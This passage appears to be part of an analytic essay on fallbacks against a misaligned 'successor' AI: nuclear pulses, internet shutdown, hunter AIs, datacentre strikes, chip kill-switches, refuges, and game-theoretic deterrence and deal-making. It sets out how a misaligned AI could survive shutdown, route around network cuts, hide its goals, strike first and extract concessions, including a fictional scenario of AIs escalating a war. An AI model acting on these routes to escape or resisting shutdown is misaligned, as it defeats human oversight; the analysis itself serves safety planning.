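The most drastic option is to explode nuclear weapons in space, creating electromagnetic pulses that induce high voltages in wires on the ground. At a peak strength of 50,000 volts per metre, a pulse would induce 500 volts in a one-centimetre wire, which could be enough to destroy small components. But a windowless building with metal siding weakens the field tenfold, so the pulse would induce about 50 volts in the same wire. Vermeer thinks large computing facilities may be especially well shielded.

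A bigger bomb would hardly help, because above a certain size the field on the ground stops getting much stronger. A higher explosion would cover more ground, but more weakly. One below 100 km could affect over a million square kilometres, but only about 100,000 of them would receive more than 75% of the peak strength. The number of explosions needed is therefore roughly

A / 100,000

where A is the area to cover in square kilometres. Vermeer estimates that it would take 50 to 100 explosions to cover the contiguous United States at this strength, and about 150 to cover a tenth of the world's land. By the same arithmetic, covering all of the land would take about 1,500. There would also have to be gaps of unknown length between explosions, to let the atmosphere recover, and the AI might use those gaps to disconnect equipment it wanted to save.

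Vermeer sets four conditions for using the pulse:

1. It must do enough damage to the electronics on the ground. Nobody can know whether it would without setting one off, though it might disrupt the power grid even if the chips survived.
2. The United States must have enough suitable weapons and be able to deliver them. This is plausible for a small number of known targets, but much less so for the whole world.
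3. The attack must hurt the AI's ability to achieve its goals more than it hurts people's efforts to survive.
4. Other nuclear powers must be unlikely to retaliate on a massive scale. Without warning and some credible signal of intent, the explosions would look just like the start of a nuclear war.

The third condition may be the hardest to meet. An AI with shielded robots or stored backups could recover while people still lacked the electricity, computers and communications they needed to fight it. The AI may need only enough electricity to run a few datacentres, whereas people need enough to supply billions with food and water.

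Vermeer's second option is to shut down the internet, so that the AI could not copy itself further or coordinate its copies. He considers three ways to do this.

| Method | What people would have to control | How the AI might get around it |
|---|---|---|
| Withdraw the routes that direct traffic between networks | Nearly all of the largest network operators, most of them probably outside the United States | Set up new routes through smaller and private networks |
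| Shut down the system that turns website names into numerical addresses | The 12 organisations that run its 13 root servers | Use stored records, or the numerical addresses themselves |
| Disconnect the physical links | Over 1,000 exchange points and up to 600 or so undersea cables | Use private lines, satellites and connections within countries |

An AI could easily do without website names, which exist for people's convenience. This limits the value of shutting down the root servers that support them, though these look like the easiest target because nine of the twelve organisations that run them are based in the United States and the other three in allied countries. The physical links are harder for the AI to replace. Vermeer thinks that disabling the 10–20 largest exchange points and key groups of undersea cables would probably disrupt most internet traffic.

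Shutting down the internet might not be enough, because the AI's copies may need to communicate very little. If they have the same goals and training, they could follow a plan made in advance, or each work out the same plan alone. A shutdown would also leave existing copies running, and people would have to find and remove them without the internet.

The third option is to release specialised AI tools. Some, which Vermeer calls digital vermin, would spread from computer to computer and use up the processing power the rogue AI needs. Others, which he calls hunter/killer AI, would find and delete copies of the rogue AI. He thinks these tools are more likely to work than the other options, but they are highly speculative. A hunter/killer AI may also need so much independence to win that people could not control it, the same dilemma that a reserve AI poses.

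Vermeer suggests that a hunter could have one important advantage, because people could give it whole datacentres while the rogue AI had to scavenge for computing power. Under a settlement, the successor would have the datacentres instead, and the hunter would have to scavenge.

Vermeer concludes that none of the three options is likely to be reliable. He would combine them, perhaps using AI tools first, then an internet shutdown, and the pulse as a last resort. But the options would interfere with one another, since the AI tools would travel over the same networks that people were trying to shut down. Vermeer is more hopeful about local and national responses that governments have coordinated before a crisis. The safeguards that Vermeer and Heitzenrater recommend would also need to be in place before a crisis.

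### Strikes on datacentres

The best-known proposal for attacking datacentres aims to deter states, not to stop an AI that has already spread. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that states will sabotage any rival's attempt to dominate the world with AI, and that this threat can keep the peace. It calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. A state would start with spying and hidden sabotage. If those failed, it could move to open cyberattacks, and then to physical attacks on datacentres or the power plants that supply them.

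Datacentres are vulnerable. According to Hendrycks and colleagues, nobody can currently defend one above ground against hypersonic missiles. Burying one would make construction take three to five times as long and could bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars.

RAND researchers doubt that the threat is credible. *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) responded to the proposal soon after it appeared. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr writes that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. He adds that there is no obvious point at which to attack, so each side would watch the other with near paranoia.

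AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* replies that intelligence agencies and cyber forces already exist to spy on rivals and prepare attacks on their technology, and need little excuse to do so. That makes states more likely to prepare, but it doesn't reduce the number of targets. Hendrycks and colleagues give Mazarr a better answer: cyberattacks would probably make missiles unnecessary. A few well-placed faults could ruin a training run, and the rival might not realise they were deliberate.

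This answer works much less well against a successor that is already running. As IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* summarizes the argument, the targets are the computers and energy supplies needed to train frontier AI. Once training is over, destroying them doesn't destroy the AI if copies run elsewhere, and a superintelligence would probably defend its own computers better than any company does today. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves warn that if even one powerful AI escapes, people may be unable to regain control.

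The number of targets also matters more when any surviving site could be dangerous. Suppose a successor runs at 300 sites and an attack on each has an independent 99% chance of success. Three sites would survive on average, and the chance of destroying all 300 would be about 5% (0.99³⁰⁰). If each attack were 99.9% reliable, that chance would rise to 74%. These figures leave out any sites the attackers don't know about.

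### What joint ownership would change

Mazarr's objection is about hitting targets in another country. If two powers jointly owned the successor, each could shut down the datacentres on its own territory, using engineers or demolition charges instead of missiles. Each would also know where the declared sites were, because the settlement would presumably list them. Vermeer's fourth condition would be easier to meet, since two governments that had agreed to act would have less reason to mistake each other's actions for an attack. Hendrycks and colleagues mention joint off-switches as one way to make deterrence more stable.

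But both governments would have to go through with it. If one destroys its half of the datacentres and the other hesitates, the first loses its share of the world's computing power while the AI keeps running, now entirely on the rival government's territory. Each government would therefore prefer the other to go first. They would do better to agree beforehand on a simultaneous shutdown than to take turns destroying a few sites at a time under observation, which would give the AI time to respond. They would still need to settle who has the authority to order the shutdown, and make separate arrangements for any sites in other countries.

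Joint ownership also changes what kind of datacentres the powers should want. To prevent a war over AI, Mazarr recommends that the United States hide, disperse and harden parts of its AI infrastructure, so that no rival could hope to destroy it. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) similarly recommends making the AI ecosystem more resilient. These precautions make sense against a foreign attack, but they would also make a misaligned successor harder to shut down. Two governments that feared their own AI more than they feared each other should prefer a few large datacentres, above ground and with little protection. Hendrycks and colleagues already favour agreements not to fortify datacentres, and would build them far from cities so that an attack would harm fewer people.

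Governments would probably find it difficult to leave their datacentres exposed, because a settlement with another country can end at short notice, and they would then be vulnerable to their former partner.

### Living without the successor

People may not be willing to shut down an AI that supplies their food, water and electricity. In 2024, a faulty update to one firm's security software grounded flights and disrupted hospitals, banks and government offices around the world, according to Gulf News. Suddenly losing an AI that ran much of the economy would presumably do far more damage.

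Infrastructure that runs without AI would reduce this damage. A water company could keep valves that people can turn by hand, and a hospital could keep paper records. Power stations would need staff who could restart the grid without the successor's help. Jackson (2026) argues in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* that resilience and risk management should be central to a country's AI strategy. Mazarr includes preparations for "operating in degraded modes", which means carrying on less well when normal systems fail.

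This kind of infrastructure makes other fallbacks more useful. It helps with Vermeer's third condition, because a pulse or an internet shutdown does less harm to people who can manage without computers. It also makes governments more willing to order a shutdown while there is still time. The main difficulty is keeping the infrastructure in working order. Staff who have never run a grid by hand will probably do it badly in an emergency, so the powers would have to practise, for example by running a region without the successor for a week each year. They would lose some output that week, but they would find out what had come to depend on the AI without anyone noticing.

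Refuges, shelters where people could live cut off from the world for months or years, are a fallback for when everything else has failed. They could work quite well against an accident. If there were ten, and each had an independent 30% chance of surviving a pandemic, the chance that at least one survived would be 97% (1 − 0.7¹⁰). Nothing directs a natural disease toward the people it missed, and it may die out when it runs out of people to infect.

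A hostile AI could keep searching. If it has a chance h of finding any given refuge each year, the chance that at least one of n refuges is still hidden after t years is

1 − (1 − (1 − h)ᵗ)ⁿ

If the AI has a 10% chance per year of finding each of ten refuges, the chance that at least one stays hidden is almost 100% after a year but only about 5% after fifty years. These figures assume that finding one refuge doesn't help the AI find the others, although a single list of suppliers might reveal them all. The survivors also couldn't expect to outlast the AI. Hendrycks and colleagues describe an AI that cripples humanity with biological weapons and then rebuilds infrastructure under its own control, over periods much longer than a human life.

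A settlement would make hiding even harder, because an underground refuge with its own generators would look like a secret datacentre. The governments could declare the refuges to avoid a false alarm, but then the AI would know where the refuges were.

Refuges still have some value because the AI might not search for them. It might be indifferent to a few thousand people who posed no threat, or people elsewhere might stop it after it had released a disease. Refuges would also protect people from the side effects of other fallbacks, such as the famine that could follow a global loss of electricity. Nobody has tested a refuge against an opponent of this kind, so these claims rest on argument alone.

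### Before and after the AI spreads

Cutting the power to every copy is realistic only while people know where all the copies are, so it depends on acting before the AI spreads. Destroying every datacentre also depends on acting before then. If the successor were designed to run in many places, there would be no such period after the handover, unless the governments began with a few sites and added others slowly.

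They could also build a shutdown into the chips. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI chips could need a fresh cryptographic signature at regular intervals to keep working, as a way to discourage smuggling. If each government had to supply half of the signature, the successor's chips, including any that nobody could find, would stop when either refused. They would also stop if nobody acted, which would help if the AI had delayed or confused the people in charge. But either government could then end the settlement alone. The lock would have to be in place before the handover, and it would fail if the successor stole the keys, broke the lock or designed later chips without it. Hendrycks and colleagues do not claim that such locks are perfectly secure.

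After the AI has spread, infrastructure that runs without it keeps much of its value, and refuges keep some. Cutting power, networks and chips also remains useful, but mainly as a way to slow the AI down. If an attack leaves the AI with a share s of its computing power, and that power then doubles every D months, the AI needs

D · log₂(1 / s)

months to get back to where it was. With a doubling time of six months, destroying 90% of its computing power would cost it about 20 months, and destroying 99% about 40. Rebuilding would take longer if people also held or destroyed the factories that make chips. It might take much less time if the AI already had factories of its own, or if it had learned to do the same work with fewer chips.

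## Can a fallback help even if it would lose?

A fallback that would probably lose to a misaligned successor AI could still protect people if the risk of losing deterred the successor from fighting. Whether this works depends on how much the successor would gain by winning and how much it can get without fighting.

### When an AI attacks

Carlsmith describes an AI as going rogue when its best plan for doing so looks better to it than the best it can get by cooperating. If the AI weighs each outcome by its probability, it attacks when

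p·W + (1 − p)·F > C

where p is its chance of success, W is the value it places on winning, F the value it places on failing, and C the value it places on cooperating. All four are the AI's own estimates, so a fallback that the AI wrongly thinks is useless won't deter it.

Suppose the AI values a successful attack at 1, a failed attack at 0 and cooperation at 0.25. It then attacks whenever its chance of success is above 25%. If that chance is 90% without a fallback, a fallback that cuts it to 60% would not deter the AI, although it would make more attacks fail. A fallback that cuts the chance to 20% prevents the attack.

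A better peaceful offer moves the threshold, which in general is (C − F) / (W − F).

| AI's chance of winning | Cooperating is worth 0.25 | Cooperating is worth 0.5 | Cooperating is worth 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | Attacks | Attacks | Attacks |
| 60% | Attacks | Attacks | Cooperates |
| 40% | Attacks | Cooperates | Cooperates |
| 20% | Cooperates | Cooperates | Cooperates |

With these values for winning and failing, a fallback that would lose more often than not can deter the AI only if the AI values cooperating more than half as much as winning. If it values cooperating at 0.25, the fallback has to succeed at least three times in four, which would be hard for any fallback to do against a superintelligence.

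People could also make winning worth less. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, give the example of a retreating army that burns its own crops. They also imagine a war between people and AIs that destroys 20% of all resources, with each side equally likely to win. Fighting would give each side 40% of the resources on average, so both should prefer any peaceful split that gives them more. By the same logic, an AI with a 90% chance of winning would hold back if the fight would destroy about three-quarters of what it wanted. But people need many of the same things, and an AI that mainly wants the resources of space might not care much about ruined factories on Earth.

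Punishing a failed attack would raise the threshold too. If failing were worth −0.5 instead of 0, the AI would need a 50% chance of success. Carlsmith is very wary of this approach, for moral and practical reasons.

Deterrence works only if the AI knows about the fallback and expects people to use it. Secrecy therefore weakens deterrence, although it would help a fallback meant to stop an attack by surprise. People might also be afraid to use the fallback. Carlsmith notes that if an AI is fighting a war for its owners, freezing it could let the enemy invade. A successor that keeps two rival powers at peace is in a similar position and may conclude that neither government would dare to switch it off.

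A patient AI might still wait for the fallback to weaken, but people could use that time to find its misalignment.

### A settlement between rival AIs

In the race ending of *AI 2027*, the AIs that design Consensus-1 face no serious opposition. AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) describes a scenario in which they do. By late 2027, two misaligned AIs, Agent-4 and the Chinese Deep-2, have gained control of weapons in several countries. The United States has an aligned AI, Elara-3, and far more computing power.

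Agent-4 and Deep-2 put their chance of taking over at only 10%, and much of that depends on turning people against one another. Waiting would make things worse for them because Elara-3 will soon be far more capable than they are, so they decide to escalate the crisis. An Iranian drone swarm hits an American company's datacentre in the United Arab Emirates, and the United States destroys much of Iran's drone infrastructure but goes no further. The two AIs now think they are unlikely to get the wider war they need, so they offer Elara-3 a deal.

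Deep-2 and Agent-4 care little for Earth and will leave it to Elara-3, but in return they want most of the rest of the universe. The three AIs agree that Deep-2 will get 50% of space and Agent-4 25%, and that Elara-3 will look after the remaining 25% for the United States and its allies. The White House accepts the deal.

The attack condition explains why a deal was possible. Agent-4 and Deep-2 expected the United States to outcompete them, so peace without a deal was worth almost nothing to them. Even a 10% chance of winning was better, but three-quarters of space was worth much more than a 10% chance of getting all of it.

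The three AIs design another AI, Consensus-1, to enforce both their deal and a public treaty on AI. Making enough chips that can run only Consensus-1 takes nearly a year. Meanwhile, the world shuts down about 90% of the computing power it uses for AI, and Agent-4 and Deep-2 stay ready to attack if the treaty collapses. They are fairly sure that Consensus-1 will honour their agreement, but they can't guarantee it, because aligning an AI is difficult even for them. In the story it does honour the agreement, and people go on to settle their quarter of space.

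The misaligned AIs would probably have lost a fight, but their threat still won them most of the universe. It worked because Elara-3 wanted to avoid mass deaths and preferred a smaller, safer share to a gamble. Agent-4 and Deep-2 were more willing to gamble, so people making an equally weak threat would have won fewer concessions from them. If a misaligned AI had a 90% chance of winning, was indifferent to risk and wanted as much of the universe as possible, it would give up at most a tenth of the universe to avoid a fight.

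A tenth might be enough, though. The Earth is a tiny part of what such an AI wants, so it might rather leave people alone than accept even a 1% risk of losing everything. If so, a fallback that would nearly always lose could still save people's lives. This argument fails if the AI can remove the risk by waiting, or if it expects the people it spares to build a rival.

The scenario is fiction, and its 10% figure is invented. Kokotajlo, commenting for the AI Futures Project, finds the upheaval and the grand treaty a bit too fast and a bit too optimistic, though he says similar things happen quite often in the exercises he helps run. He thinks the United States might have kept racing and won everything, or that a world war might have started. Steven, the scenario's main author, finds it just as plausible that the deal collapses, and says he had it hold largely because that was easier to model.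 He also tried an ending without Consensus-1 and another in which it served many nations, but both ran into problems. He doesn't know whether this reflects something real or only a lack of imagination.

### What people could offer

Carlsmith calls this approach "rewarding cooperation" and sets several conditions for it to work. The AI has to want the reward and believe that people will give it. The reward must improve the AI's prospects under cooperation more than its prospects in a rebellion. It has to be large enough to change the AI's choice, but still worth giving. And the AI must not be so dominant that it could take the reward for itself.

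The easiest offers are those an AI company could make alone. It could give an AI limited control over a secure cluster of computers, or over what happens to its future copies. It could promise amnesty to an AI that reports its own misalignment or another AI's, and reward only reports that people can verify. It could also save the AI's weights and reward it years later, once people can tell what it wanted and whether it cooperated. Carlsmith thinks short-term promises are the easiest to keep. But they appeal mainly to AIs with short-term goals, and long-term goals are more likely to lead an AI to seek power.

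Offers work best on an AI that is easy to satisfy. Suppose an AI could get 90% of everything it values from 1% of the world's resources. If people gave it that 1% in return for cooperating, a fallback that succeeded only 15% of the time would be enough to deter it. An AI that always wanted more would need a much larger share, and people might reasonably refuse to give it one.

Salib and Goldstein, a law professor and a philosopher, propose changing the law so that AIs can trade with people. They start from a simple game in which each side can attack the other or leave it alone. Attacking includes shutting an AI down or retraining it to have different goals.

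| | People attack | People leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, people 0 |
| AI leaves people alone | AI 0, people 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and get 1,000 when they could have had 3,000. Threatening the AI with further punishment doesn't help, because it already expects people to destroy it.

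A legal right not to be deleted might help a little. In a second version of the game, an AI that obeys people while they exploit it gets 1,500, which is better than the 1,000 it would get from a war. But the result depends on the exact numbers. If obeying were worth 900, attacking would again be the better choice. The AI might also doubt that people would keep respecting the right once violating it became profitable.

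Salib and Goldstein want AIs to have the rights to make contracts, own property and sue, as companies already do. A contract in which people and AIs promised not to destroy each other would be worthless, since nobody would be left to sue after a breach. But an AI could agree to supply a cure for a cancer in return for computing power. If the two sides made billions of such trades, each would lose a lot by destroying the other. The law could also make these rights conditional on the AI not using its wealth to become more dangerous.

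Deals are promising with AIs that have to earn what they get. They can offer less to a successor AI that already runs most of the world's computers, because the settlement would have given it much of what it could hope to gain. It is therefore more promising to make deals before the handover, including with the AIs that will design the successor.

### Why an AI might turn down a deal

An AI may not believe the offer. Carlsmith points out that researchers often feed AIs false information to test them, and have sometimes made offers they did not intend to honour. The fake attacks that help people test a reserve AI could therefore make it harder to bargain with one. He suggests reserving a channel that nobody ever uses to lie to the AI, and giving lie-detector tests to the people who make an offer. He is fairly optimistic that a very capable AI could recognise a genuine promise.

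Making the promise genuine may be harder. A settlement might require two rival governments to keep their word for decades, through changes of leadership. If the AI sees a 40% chance that they will deliver a reward worth 0.75, and expects nothing otherwise, the offer is worth only 0.3 to it.

People would also need to trust the AI to keep its side of a deal. The AIs in the 2026 scenario solve this problem by building a more powerful AI to enforce their deal. Two governments could only do the same with their successor by building another one, which might also be misaligned.

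Another obstacle is that people can't easily reward a misaligned AI with something it values if it is hiding its goals. Carlsmith suggests offering computing power or freedom, which are useful for almost any goal. How the AI uses them may also reveal its goals. If an AI claims that it only wants to be helpful but uses the computers it was given for something bizarre, people have learned that it was lying.

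However, resources can also help an AI attack. Suppose a gift raises the value of cooperating from 0.25 to 0.35, but also raises the AI's chance of winning from 20% to 40%. The AI would have cooperated without the gift, but with it, the AI attacks. So a reward should be something the AI enjoys only while people remain in charge, or something of little use in a fight.

The most serious objection is that a far stronger AI has little to gain from any deal. If it is 99% sure of winning, and failing is worth nothing to it, it should only accept an offer worth at least 99% as much to it as victory. Salib and Goldstein accept that cooperation is impossible at the limit of AI power, but they think an AI would have to be extremely powerful to reach that limit, able to win while losing almost nothing and so quickly that people could not even destroy their own resources first.

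Salib and Goldstein add that trade can benefit an AI that is better than people at everything. If an hour of its research is worth $1,000, it loses money by spending that hour on a repair that a person would do for $50. This principle, called comparative advantage, is correct, but it doesn't show that the AI would keep people alive. They concede that the benefit could disappear if people used up something the AI was short of, such as energy. The AI might also build robots that do the repair for less than $50. Carlsmith, too, is most optimistic about rewarding weaker AIs, and doubts that rewards alone could do much to restrain a superintelligence with badly misaligned goals and many ways to win.

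### Striking first

A fallback can provoke the attack it is meant to prevent. Suppose a misaligned successor has a 40% chance of winning today but waits because it expects that chance to reach 90% within a few years. Then the two governments announce that they will have a reserve AI ready in twelve months, which will hold the successor's chance to 20%. If cooperating is worth as much to the successor as a 25% chance of winning, its best choice is now to attack before the reserve is ready. Agent-4 and Deep-2 similarly escalate because they expect Elara-3 to overtake them.

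The fallback still helps people in this example, because it lowers their chance of defeat from 90% to 40%. They would have been even better off if the reserve had been ready before they switched the successor on. Governments should therefore finish their fallbacks before the handover and be careful about announcing major improvements afterwards.

The fallback does more harm if it provokes an AI that would otherwise never have attacked. Suppose cooperating is worth 0.5 to an AI whose chance of winning is 45% and will not rise. The AI cooperates. A new off switch cuts its chance of winning to 40%, but the AI thinks there is a 30% chance that a nervous government will use the switch on it even if it behaves well. Cooperating is now worth only 0.35, so the AI attacks. False alarms are therefore harmful even if they never lead to a shutdown, because the AI can anticipate them.

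The trading rights that Salib and Goldstein propose would reduce this danger but not remove it. In their model of a world with such rights, peace is the best outcome for both sides, but a side that expects an attack should still attack first. A fallback that people could trigger in seconds, on weak evidence, would give the AI more reason to expect an attack. The governments could give it less reason by publishing what evidence they would require before using the fallback, and by promising to restart the AI after any pause in which they found nothing wrong. But publishing those requirements would also show a misaligned AI what evidence to hide.

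### Handing over too soon

Having a fallback may also make the two governments willing to hand over authority to an AI they would otherwise have rejected. Suppose every misaligned successor causes a catastrophe unless a fallback stops it. Without a fallback, the governments refuse to go ahead until they have cut the risk of misalignment to 10%, so the risk of catastrophe is also 10%. With a fallback that stops 20% of failures, they feel safe enough to accept a 15% risk of misalignment, and the risk of catastrophe rises to 0.15 × 0.8, or 12%.

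In general, if the fallback stops a share r of failures and the governments would otherwise accept a risk m, having it makes them less safe once they accept a risk of misalignment above

m / (1 − r)

which is 12.5% in this example. The governments could pass that point without meaning to take more risk. If they believed that the fallback stopped a third of failures, a 15% risk of misalignment would seem to leave them with the same 10% risk of catastrophe as before. Overestimating a fallback would be easy, because nobody can test one against a real superintelligence.

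The AI Futures Project's scenario includes an example of this. Agent-4 assures governments that they can "pull the plug" if it stops serving their national interest. More than a dozen begin using it cautiously for low-stakes tasks, and within weeks many have put it in charge of targeting their missiles and drones. The scenario is fiction, and there is no direct evidence of how much having a fallback would lead real governments to relax their standards.

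The governments could guard against this by agreeing on the maximum acceptable risk of misalignment before they learn how good the fallback is. A separate team could then prepare the fallback, and the governments would treat any protection it gave as a bonus. This would be hard to keep up if the two powers were close to war and wanted the successor quickly.

Deterrence could also make up for some of the harm. The 12% figure assumes that every misaligned successor attacks. If the fallback deterred more than one in six of them, the risk of catastrophe would fall back below 10%. But a fallback that stops only 20% of attacks leaves the AI with an 80% chance of winning, so it would deter only an AI that valued peace at least 80% as much as victory. The governments would need reason to think that at least a sixth of misaligned successors would be that easy to satisfy and would remain so as their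 power grew.
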